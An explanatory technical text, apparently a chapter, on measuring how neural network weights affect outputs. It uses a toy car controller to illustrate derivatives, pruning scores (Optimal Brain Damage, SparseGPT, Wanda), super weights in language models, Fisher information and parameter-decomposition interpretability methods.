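Examples in the same batch can also affect one another, for instance through batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the batch. Mikulski and Uhl (2026) found in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* that when this happens, a common software shortcut returns wrong derivatives without warning. They were computing derivatives with respect to inputs, but the same mixing would make a weight's sensitivity in state B depend on which other states were in the batch.

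Finite differences provide a check that needs no calculus. The engineer moves the weight by a small step ε in each direction, runs the network twice, and divides:

∂u/∂w ≈ (u(w + ε) − u(w − ε)) ÷ 2ε

For the weight from x2 to h3 in state B, a step of 0.1 gives commands of −1.8 and −0.6. Their difference, −1.2, divided by 0.2 is −6, as expected. A step of 0.4 gives an estimate of −5.5, because h3 switches off at the lower setting. Very small steps are also inaccurate, because computers store a limited number of digits. Subtracting two nearly equal commands leaves mostly rounding error, and dividing by a small ε magnifies it.

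Mikulski and Uhl show that the best step for a first derivative is proportional to the cube root of the number format's precision, which is the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent. That cube root is about 0.005 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.2 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. A step of 0.2 would be 40% of the weight from x2 to h3, so it is better to run the check in a more precise format. The best step also depends on the function, so it makes sense to try several steps and look for a range where the answer stays the same.

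Finite differences need two runs for every weight. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls this growth in computation the main obstacle to using them in machine learning, where models can have billions of weights. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends them mainly for checking gradient code and for functions that have few variables and whose inner workings are unavailable. For a controller, an engineer can use them to check a dozen sensitivities, or to measure how one weight affects the smallest gap in a simulated rollout when the simulator can't supply a gradient.

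### Changes that are too large for the derivative

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but repairs are often large. Suppose the engineer lowers the weight from x2 to h3 from 0.5 to 0.25. In state B, the derivative predicts a command of −1.2 + 0.25 × 6 = 0.3, which matches the controller's actual command. If the engineer instead lowers the weight to 0.1, the derivative predicts 1.2, but the actual command is 0.8, because h3 switches off when the weight reaches about 0.17 and lowering it further has no effect.

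Underestimating the effect of a change is more dangerous than overestimating it. In state A, the sensitivity to h3's bias is zero because h3 is off. Yet raising the bias from −1 to 1 turns h3 on and moves the command from 0.8 to −0.2, so the car brakes on an empty road. A sensitivity of zero therefore doesn't mean that a weight or bias is safe to change. It helps to check the unit's reading before ReLU as well.

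Changing several weights at once adds another error. In state B, lowering h3's incoming weight to 0.4 should raise the command by 0.6, and weakening its outgoing weight to −0.8 should raise it by 0.4. Together they raise it by 0.88 instead of 1, because each change reduces the effect of the other.

Muriithi and colleagues saw such errors build up in a trained network. They trained a small classifier to tell points in a disc from points in a ring around it, then used its weight sensitivities to find a combined change to all the weights that should rotate its decision boundary. When they took many small steps, recalculating the direction of the weight change after each one, the boundary rotated roughly as predicted. When they calculated the direction once and kept following it, the boundary strayed substantially from the prediction. Before training, the fixed direction worked nearly as well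 as the recalculated one, so a test on an untrained network would have missed the problem.

### Two identical controllers with different sensitivities

Suppose the engineer multiplies h3's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10. The unit becomes

h3 = ReLU(5·x2 − 10), with an outgoing weight of −0.1

In state B the unit's activation is 20, and it still contributes 20 × −0.1 = −2 to the command. The controller gives the same command as before for every input, but the sensitivity to the incoming weight shrinks from −6 to −0.6, and the sensitivity to the outgoing weight grows from 2 to 20. Someone comparing these sensitivities would therefore reach opposite conclusions in the two states about which weight affects the command more.

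Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of rescaling to challenge the theory that networks generalise better when their error changes little with their weights. They showed that rescaling a ReLU network can make some second derivatives of the error arbitrarily large without changing what the network does. According to *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), if units are ranked by how much their activations vary, rescaling can also put them in any order. The gated units of recent language models can be rescaled in the same way, because one of the two factors in their activation is proportional to the weights in w_in.

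Training leads to one particular scaling because gradient descent treats equivalent versions of a network differently, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes. But this does not make one unit's scaling comparable with another's.

Multiplying each sensitivity by its weight solves the problem, because the product is the same in both controllers: 0.5 × −6 = −3 in the original and 5 × −0.6 = −3 in the rescaled one. The product measures the effect of a proportional change, so raising the weight by 1% lowers the command by 0.03 in both. The plain sensitivity is still the right choice for changes of a fixed size, such as when an engineer rounds all the weights to two decimal places to fit them on a small chip.

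A weight of zero always has a product of zero, even when the output is sensitive to it. In state B, the unused unit h4 has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0. The command's sensitivity to that weight is 2, so an engineer could change the braking by adjusting the weight. The product is 0, which correctly reflects that the weight currently contributes nothing.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) warns that rescaling is only one way to write the same function with different weights. The engineer could also give h3 and h4 outgoing weights of −0.5 each. The commands would stay the same, but the product for h3's incoming weight would fall from −3 to −1.5, because h4 would now supply half of their combined contribution to the commands.

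### Summaries over a driving log

Each weight has a sensitivity in every state, but an engineer usually wants one number per weight. Signed averages are a poor choice because positive and negative values cancel. If a weight ran directly from x1 to the command, its sensitivity would be 2 in states A and B and −1 in state C. The average would be zero in a log with twice as many records of C as of A and B combined. Muriithi and colleagues avoid this by using the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared sensitivity. One could also average the absolute values.

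| Weight | State A | State B | State C | Mean size | Root mean square | Root mean square × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 (1.0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| x2 to h3 (0.5) | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.04 | 0.52 |

By mean size, the command is nearly three times as sensitive to the weight from x1 as to the weight from x2. The root mean square gives more influence to rare large values, so it ranks the weight from x2 first. Multiplying by the weights puts the weight from x1 first again. A published ranking of weights "by sensitivity" could use any of these three summaries, and the choice can change which weight ranks first. The separate column for state B is still needed with all three.

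### Sensitivity of the training loss

Many tools report the gradient of the training loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, instead of the gradient of the output. Suppose the loss in each state is half the squared difference between the command u and the command t that the engineers wanted. Then

L = ½(u − t)²

∂L/∂w = (u − t) · ∂u/∂w

If the engineers want −1.5 in state B, the loss gradient for the weight from x2 to h3 is 0.3 × −6 = −1.8, so raising the weight would reduce the loss. If they want −1.2, the loss gradient is zero, even though the command is just as sensitive to the weight. The loss gradient helps find changes that would improve the fit, but it doesn't identify which weights control the command.

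Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient of the average loss is close to zero for every weight, so ranking the weights by this gradient would produce mostly noise. Changing a weight by Δ from the minimum still raises the average loss by about ½·h·Δ², where h is the second derivative, or curvature, of the average loss with respect to that weight.

For squared error, the curvature is an average of two terms, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) set out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. One is the square of the output's sensitivity. The other is the error, u − t, multiplied by the second derivative of the output. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, show that for ReLU networks the second term vanishes for any single weight, except exactly where a unit switches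 on or off. Between those points, the output is a straight-line function of the weight. The curvature is then

h = average of (∂u/∂w)²

This is the square of the root mean square in the table, so it is 1.08 for the weight from x2 and 0.40 for the weight from x1. The root mean square is therefore the natural summary when we care about squared error.

### Predicting the effect of deleting a weight

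Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, which is a change of Δ = −w. Putting this into the curvature formula gives the predicted rise in the loss:

score = ½ · h · w²

This score comes from *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla on pruning, which means removing weights to make a network smaller. They simplified the full expression for the rise in the loss by dropping the terms that depend on the gradient, because the network is at a minimum, and the terms above second order. They also dropped the cross-terms, which describe how deleting one weight alters the effect of deleting another. They could then compute the curvatures for all the weights in a backward run that takes about as long as computing the gradient.

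Optimal Brain Damage tested the scores on a network for reading handwritten digits, which had about 2,600 adjustable parameters. Adding up the scores of the deleted parameters predicted the loss well until roughly 800 had been deleted. After that, the neglected terms became too large. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect the score of a weight w, because h, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, falls by the same factor as w² rises.

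In the toy controller, the score is 0.20 for the weight from x1 and 0.135 for the weight from x2. If the original commands are the desired ones, deleting the weight from x1 raises the average loss by 0.20, as predicted. Deleting the weight from x2 raises it by only 0.06, because h3 switches off before the weight reaches zero. The weight from x2, which lets the car brake for a short gap, is therefore the better one to delete by both the predicted and the actual increase in loss.

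Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found large cross-terms in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps these terms and uses them to adjust the remaining weights so that they make up for the deleted one. The score becomes

score = w² ÷ (2 · [H⁻¹])

H is the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, and [H⁻¹] is the deleted weight's entry on the diagonal of the inverse of that table. Without cross-terms, this entry is 1 ÷ h, and the formula is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and Stork compute the entry of H for two weights by multiplying the output's sensitivities to each weight and averaging the product over the training examples.

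The adjustment can go badly wrong if the sensitivities are zero in most states. Suppose the engineer deletes the weight from x2 to h3 and allows only h3's bias to change. The sensitivities to the weight and the bias are −6 and −1 in state B, and zero everywhere else in the log. The method therefore raises the bias from −1 to 2, which keeps h3 at 2 in state B, and predicts no rise in the loss. But h3 now has an activation of 2 in every state, and the car brakes on an empty road. The prediction fails because h3 was off in states A and C, so the derivatives there are zero and don't reflect the effect of switching it on. Rerunning the log after the adjustment would reveal the fault.

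Storing H is also difficult. It has more than 6.5 million entries for the digit network and would have a billion billion for a model with a billion weights. In the follow-up paper *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) explored a less demanding version that keeps only the directions with the largest curvature. An engineer considering one particular repair doesn't need all of H. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes how to multiply a matrix closely related to H by any chosen combination of weight changes, using about as much computation as backpropagation. The result gives the predicted rise in the loss for that combination.

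### Fisher information

Many networks output probabilities, such as the chance of each possible next word or of each button press in a game. For these, the usual measure of weight sensitivity is the Fisher information. Its value for one weight is

F = average over inputs of E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²]

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to output y on input x, and E averages over the possible outputs in proportion to those probabilities. Changing the weight by a small Δ alters the network's probabilities by about ½·F·Δ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

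Suppose a version of the car controller brakes with probability 1 ÷ (1 + eᵘ). In state B, u is −1.2, so the probability of braking is 0.77. The sensitivity of u to the weight from x2 to h3 is −6, so F for that weight is 0.77 × 0.23 × (−6)² = 6.4. If u were −6 and its sensitivity to the weight were the same, the probability of braking would be 0.998 and F would be only 0.09. F can therefore be small when a network gives one choice a probability near 1, even if a large change in the weight would reverse that choice.

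Some controllers instead draw their command at random from a bell curve centred on u. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, F is the average of (∂u/∂w)², which equals the curvature for squared error. Replacing h with F in the Optimal Brain Damage score gives a common pruning score, ½·F·w².

Many researchers compute the "empirical Fisher", which uses the outputs recorded in the data instead of averaging over the network's own probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues argue that, despite its name, this doesn't estimate the Fisher information. For the bell-curve controller, it is the average of (u − t)² · (∂u/∂w)², where t is the recorded command. If the recorded commands match u exactly, it is zero for every weight, however sensitive u is to that weight. It matches the true Fisher information only if the recorded commands scatter around u as widely as the bell curve implies. Papers often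 call both quantities "the Fisher", so readers have to check the formula to tell which one was computed.

The empirical version still works well enough for several practical purposes. Li and colleagues used it to prune networks, merge them, and preserve old skills while training new ones, and it did much better than simple alternatives in most of their tests. Computing it took 2.5 seconds for a small image classifier and more than 14 hours for a comparison of language tasks. They also tried replacing it with the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a very common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. This takes almost no time and performed about as well as the empirical Fisher in all six of their settings.

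An engineer can use this shortcut only if the developers saved Adam's running averages, which they rarely publish with a model. The shortcut also gives only one number per weight, so the engineer would still have to compute the sensitivities in state B separately.

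## Which weights turn out to matter

The most direct test of a sensitivity score is to delete weights and measure the damage. Le Cun and colleagues did this in 1990 with their digit-reading network. Deleting the parameters with the smallest predicted effect on the loss first did much less damage than deleting the smallest parameters first. Random deletion did so much damage that its curve couldn't be shown on the same scale. When they retrained the network after pruning, its performance on new digits stayed almost the same until about 1,500 of its 2,578 parameters were gone.

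They also charted the scores for an older network with 10,000 parameters and were surprised to find that they could remove large groups of parameters. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the total. The removed weights mattered for fitting the training digits, where the squared error rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits without them.

### Removing half of a language model

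The simplest way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights, but Hassibi and Stork warned in the 1990s that this often removes the wrong ones. When Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tried it on OPT-175B, a large language model with 175 billion parameters, accuracy held up only until 10% of the weights were gone and collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method, SparseGPT, removed 50% to 60% of the weights, or about 100 billion, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

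SparseGPT handles each layer separately. It records the layer's inputs on a sample of text, then looks for a way to set many of the layer's weights to zero while keeping its outputs close to the originals. It goes through the weights column by column. Whenever it deletes a weight, it uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to adjust weights in the columns it hasn't reached yet, which offsets the deletion's effect on the layer's outputs.

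Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, showed that a much simpler method does about as well at 50%. Their method, Wanda, scores a weight by

score = |w| × ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations that enter the weight over the sample. This joins the two measurements, because the activation entering a weight is also the sensitivity of the receiving unit's total to that weight. The square of the score is the summed squared change in that total if the weight is deleted. Wanda omits the backward signal, so it needs no gradients, but its scores don't reflect whether the receiving unit has any influence on the output.

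Wanda compares only the weights that enter the same unit. For the car's command over the driving log, the scores are as follows.

| Weight | Size | ‖a‖ | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to command | 0.4 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| h2 to command | 0.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| h3 to command | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Pruning by size would delete h3's weight last. Wanda would delete h2's weight first and h3's next. Without h2's weight, the car would no longer slow down when it was too fast. If the log held one record of state B instead of three, h3's score would be 2.0, and Wanda would first delete h3's weight, which makes the car brake for the car ahead.

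Studies of pruned language models mostly report perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing at random among six equally likely ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the smallest half of LLaMA-7B's weights, its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29. It rose only to 7.26 when they chose the half to remove with Wanda and to 7.22 with SparseGPT, which both take activations into account. Activations matter because a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda computed its scores in half a second, while SparseGPT took more than three minutes.

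Pruning hurt larger models less. After half its weights were removed, LLaMA-65B averaged 66.7% on seven tasks, compared with 67.0% before, though its perplexity rose from 3.56 to 4.57. The model can therefore do those tasks almost as well without the deleted weights, but this doesn't explain how the remaining 32 billion weights do them. It also doesn't identify a single set of weights that matters, since methods that score weights differently reach nearly the same perplexity.

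### Removing 90% or more

Models pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT get much worse once more than 50% or 60% of their weights are removed, and improving the choice of weights has helped only a little. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights. With 80% of the weights removed, this lowered LLaMA3-8B's perplexity from 203 to 172, which is still too high for the model to be useful.

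The best results come from training the model while pruning it. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) introduced ELSA, which does this, and used it to remove up to 99% of a model's weights. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) improved on ELSA with ETAPS, in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*. The table gives their perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.47 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Wanda | SparseGPT | ELSA | ETAPS |
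|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77 | 28 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| 99% | 124,000 | 15,100 | 55.6 | 46.1 |

At 90% sparsity, even the best model has lost most of its ability. Its average accuracy on seven tasks is 38.8%, down from 60.2%, while the ruined models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT score about 32%.

ETAPS removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small set of adjustments to the remaining weights after each stage. It scores each weight by its size times the average absolute gradient of the loss. Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested each part of the method with 90% of the weights removed. The full method gave a perplexity of 21. Perplexity rose to 33 when they scored weights by size alone or averaged the gradients with their signs, to 34 when they made all the removals in a single step, and to 463 when they left out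 the training.

A pruned network's performance depends mostly on the training after weights are deleted, so it is limited evidence about the original network. It mainly shows how well the remaining weights can be trained to replace the deleted ones. A deleted weight may have been useful in the original network even if the retrained network performs well without it.

### One weight that wrecks a language model

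Most weights can be removed individually with little effect, but a few cannot. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight of Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
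| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Activations reveal the super weight, which ranking by size would miss because it isn't the largest weight in the model. It is in the second weight matrix of an early MLP layer, where it multiplies a unit's unusually large activation and produces an enormous value in the residual stream. That value stays at the same place and size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. To find the weight, Yu and colleagues ran one prompt and looked for a layer where both a unit's activation and an entry of the layer's output spiked. The candidate was the weight connecting the two. They found at most six such weights in any model.

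Restoring the large number after deleting the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model's output in other ways. Deleting it made common words and punctuation more likely. For example, "the" became about twice as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

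Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead of looking for activation spikes, and reported no harm. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but this is doubtful because those five models may have super weights that the search missed.

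*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) provides better evidence that models differ. Wesel did look for spikes, in several mixture-of-experts models, and found candidate super weights in all of them, but zeroing these weights stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text. Some spikes appeared with the original paper's demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a single prompt can produce false candidates.

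The three weights that broke Qwen3-MoE belong to three experts already identified in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025). Removing those three of the model's 6,144 experts cut its score on a set of school maths problems from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing random experts had almost no effect.

In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of the 15,677 experts reduced the score on a harder set of maths problems from 97.6% to 4%, and on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 79% to zero. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, still lower than that of the intact LLaMA-2-7B, so someone who judged the pruned model by perplexity alone would have thought it still worked.

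These weights seem to support a general mechanism that produces attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of some heads' attention whatever the text is about. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how a few early MLP layers greatly amplify certain tokens, which normalisation then turns into nearly identical inputs for the attention layers. Su and colleagues found that the sinks collapsed without the super experts, and Wesel found that removing Qwen3-MoE's super weights reduced attention to the first token. Wesel also notes that Yu and colleagues considered super weights unrelated to attention sinks, so the connection may depend on the model.

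### Rounding and hardware faults

Engineers often round weights so that a network uses less memory. The simplest method divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into equal steps and moves every weight to the nearest one. One very large weight widens the range, which makes the steps coarser for all the others. Clipping large weights avoids this, but it would damage a super weight. Yu and colleagues set the super weight aside, clipped and rounded the rest, then restored it. This let them round much larger blocks of weights together.

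Small errors in billions of weights can do less harm than a large error in one. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B and stored the rest in four bits each, and its perplexity hardly rose.

In the toy controller, rounding every weight to the nearest quarter changes only the two 0.4s, which become 0.5 in magnitude. The command in state B goes from −1.2 to −1.0, so the car still brakes. A hardware fault can be much worse. If one flipped bit in memory reverses the sign of h3's outgoing weight, the command in state B becomes 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8, and the car accelerates hard towards the vehicle in front. The other 97 commands in the log stay the same.

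### Combinations of weights that hardly matter

We need the Fisher information for every pair of weights to find which changes cancel each other out, because the sensitivities of single weights don't show this. For the bell-curve controller, the Fisher information values form the same table, H, that Optimal Brain Surgeon uses.

Each eigenvector of the table is a combination of weight changes and has an eigenvalue λ. Moving the weights a small distance Δ along an eigenvector changes the network's output probabilities by about ½·λ·Δ². In many models with a lot of parameters, a few eigenvalues are large and most are tiny. Physicists call such models "sloppy", because most combined changes to their parameters barely alter the output.

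The toy controller has seven non-zero weights and biases. Over the driving log, their eigenvalues are 3.0, 1.1, 0.4 and four zeros, which are exact because the log contains only three different states. For example, lowering the x2-to-h3 weight from 0.5 to 0.4 and raising h3's bias from −1 to −0.4 leaves all 100 commands in the log unchanged. In state B, h3 is still 0.4 × 6 − 0.4 = 2, and it stays off in states A and C. But the two controllers behave differently on the road, because h3 now switches on when the gap is one metre too short instead of two.

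The command in state B is very sensitive to the weight from x2 when only that weight changes, but the weight can change freely if the bias changes to offset it. SparseGPT uses this when it adjusts the remaining weights after a deletion. Even when only a few eigenvalues are large, many weights can matter, because each eigenvector can involve thousands of them. Rescaling a unit also changes the eigenvalues, just as it changes the sensitivities to single weights.

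### Changing the data instead of the weights

*Structural Inference* (2025) interprets a network by letting its weights vary. It considers a range of weight settings around the trained network, giving higher probability to those that fit the training data better. For one part of the network, such as an attention head, it averages a chosen quantity over this range. It then measures how much the average changes when the data shift slightly, for example towards more computer code. It calls the rate of change that part's susceptibility to the shift. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

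The chosen quantity is related to the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that depends on how far the weights can move without raising the loss. The curvatures in the toy controller roughly illustrate how this works. Replacing one record of state A with another of state B shifts the data towards short gaps. The curvature for the weight from x2 to h3 then rises from 1.08 to 1.44, while the curvature for the weight from x1 to h1 stays at 0.40, so the shift identifies the path through h3.

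*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to single tokens by making one token in one context slightly more common in the data. This gives each token a list of responses, one for each part of the network. *Patterning* (2026) uses these responses to find the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues sequences repeated from earlier in the text. It then tries to influence how the circuit forms by changing how much those tokens count in training. Using the responses this way is more demanding than using them to label the parts of a finished network, because it tests a prediction about what training will produce.

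### Sensitivity and storage

The weights that affect a behaviour most don't necessarily store it. Llama-7B can't complete "Winter is" without the super weight, for example, but it can't complete much else either, so the weight doesn't hold a fact about winter.

The toy controller has the same problem on a smaller scale. In state B, the command is equally sensitive to the outgoing weights of h1 and h3 (2 for each), although only h3 makes the car brake. An engineer who wants a command of −1.7 there can change h3's weight from −1.0 to −1.25 or h1's from 0.4 to 0.15. That the h1 edit works doesn't show that h1 stores the braking. This edit also cuts the throttle in state A from 0.8 to 0.3.

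Researchers used patching to find the layers of a language model that seemed to store a fact, then edited those layers and treated success as confirmation that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the patching results did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that editing other layers could also change the fact. The paper points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one, or that stronger patching effects go with better edits.

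Important weights can be unusually bad ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the most prominent weights in OLMo-1B, in sets of 100 to 8,192. The model's accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%. They ran the random comparison only once, and their sets were much larger than the handful of super weights that Yu and colleagues found per model. Still, the result is a good reason to try edits in several places in a network, and to check each edit on inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

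## Grouping weights into mechanisms

In the toy controller, braking for a short gap depends on the weight from x2 to h3, h3's bias and h3's outgoing weight. None of these numbers means much alone, because rescaling h3 changes all three without changing the braking. In a large network, one mechanism may use thousands of weights, and each weight may belong to many mechanisms.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often a single weight has a describable role. They took weights from the MLP layers of four small language models, set each to zero in turn, and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict from nearby tokens when the weight mattered. To pass, the program had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, and the places it left out could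 account for at most 25%.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, only 0.4% of the weights passed reliably on fresh text, compared with 15% of the nonzero weights in a model whose training had forced most weights to zero. One weight in the sparse model mattered only at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. The programs could test only for particular tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning would have failed even if its role was clear. Still, so few weights passed in Pythia-70m that most explanations will have to group weights together.

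### Writing the weights as a sum

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into parameter components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, though many of these values may be zero, and the components add up to the original weights. For example, knowing that the sky is blue might involve many units in several layers, but a single component could hold all the weights responsible. Ablating that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

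Later versions of the method build components from smaller pieces, each of which belongs to one weight matrix. The toy controller's incoming weights form a small matrix.

| | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| To h1 | 1 | 0 |
| To h2 | −1 | 0 |
| To h3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each piece consists of two lists of numbers. The list v gives the pattern of inputs that the piece reads, and the list u gives the pattern it writes to the units. The piece's weight from input j to unit i is uᵢ × vⱼ. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. The whole table is then

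W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Two pieces are enough here. A speed piece reads x1 and writes 1 to h1 and −1 to h2, while a gap piece reads x2 and writes 0.5 to h3. A larger table can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

A second network, trained along with the pieces, takes the original network's activations and gives every piece an importance score g between 0 and 1 on each input. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by

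m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 always stays intact. If the score is 0, the procedure may remove the piece, keep it or weaken it, and the output should stay the same in every case. In state A, the gap piece can have a score of 0 because x2 is zero. In state B it needs a score of 1, since halving it would reduce h3 from 2 to 0.5 and the command would be 0.3 instead of −1.2.

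Training aims for four properties. One is that the pieces and the remainder must add up to the original weights, which the formula guarantees. Another is that few pieces should be necessary on any input, so training includes a penalty on the scores. Without this penalty, the second network could give every piece a score of 1.

The output must also stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary pieces is removed. This rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Suppose a decomposition has one component for each state of the road. Component A contains the weight from x1 to h1, component B contains that weight again plus the one from x2 to h3, and component C contains the weight from x1 to h2. The remainder cancels the duplicate. In state B, component B alone gives the correct command, −1.2. If component A is also kept, h1 doubles to 4 and the command becomes −0.4.

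Finally, each piece should be simple. The speed piece is necessary in all 100 states of the driving log, but it does two jobs, because h1 uses it when the car is too slow and h2 uses it when the car is too fast. Splitting it gives one piece that is necessary in 63 states and another that is necessary in 37. The total is still 100, so the penalty on the scores doesn't favour the split. The 2026 version therefore adds a penalty proportional to s · log₂(1 + s) for each piece, where s is roughly the number of inputs for which the piece is necessary. Splitting the speed piece lowers this penalty from 666 to 572.

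### From gradients to worst-case ablation

Braun and colleagues published the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. On each batch of inputs, the method used gradients to estimate how much every component affected the output. It then kept a preset number of the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the output without the others. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but every component took as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on the preset number, and gradients can be misleading, as they were for h3 when the brakes had reached their limit.

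*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) dealt with all three problems. It introduced the rank-one pieces, which take much less memory, and replaced the gradients and the preset number with learned importance scores. It also drew r at random, so that training would sample many combinations of ablations.

One of their tests used a 50-unit network trained to compute 100 simple functions. The method found 100 pieces in the incoming weights, one for each function and each spread over many units. The earlier method had also split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, but the new one found a single block of 50 pieces that worked together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen preset number caused the earlier method's error. In toy networks with several layers, their own results still varied with the random starting point.

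Random ablation turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces each change the car's command by 0.05, half upwards and half downwards. Their total effect is zero when all are present or all are absent. With random values of r, the command is typically off by about 0.14. But keeping every piece that raises the command and removing every piece that lowers it would shift the command by 2.5, and the car in state B would accelerate instead of braking.

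*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which a team at Goodfire and elsewhere published in April 2026, therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition. It keeps the random ablations but adds a gradient-based search for the values of r that damage the output most. Training then improves the pieces and scores until the output withstands those ablations too. When the team trained without this search, an adversary could make the supposedly faithful decomposition predict text worse than random guessing.

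A perfect score on the adversarial test isn't necessarily desirable. In superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and an adversary with complete freedom can make that noise add up, as in the example of the 100 pieces. To find systematic faults instead, the team makes the adversary in its evaluation use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts. The team hasn't settled how much robustness is enough.

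### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Only 9,972 of the pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were necessary for each token.

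Finding the pieces took a lot of computing. Based on its published dimensions, the network that scores them has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the necessary pieces, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test shows a larger weakness. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the model's predictions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original ones. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some ablations of supposedly unnecessary pieces severely damage the output.

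The team compared the pieces with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active items from a long learned list. With each method's usual training, the pieces raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, however the team counted them. This was partly because transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer, while the pieces had learned to reproduce the final output. When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared, and some transcoders did better than the pieces.

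How well those transcoders worked depended heavily on the activations they received, though. One set raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as it had in training, but by about 3 when each received activations that the earlier transcoders had already altered. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. The transcoders had apparently learned to do well in only one set-up, so they are a poor basis for predicting what the model will do after an edit.

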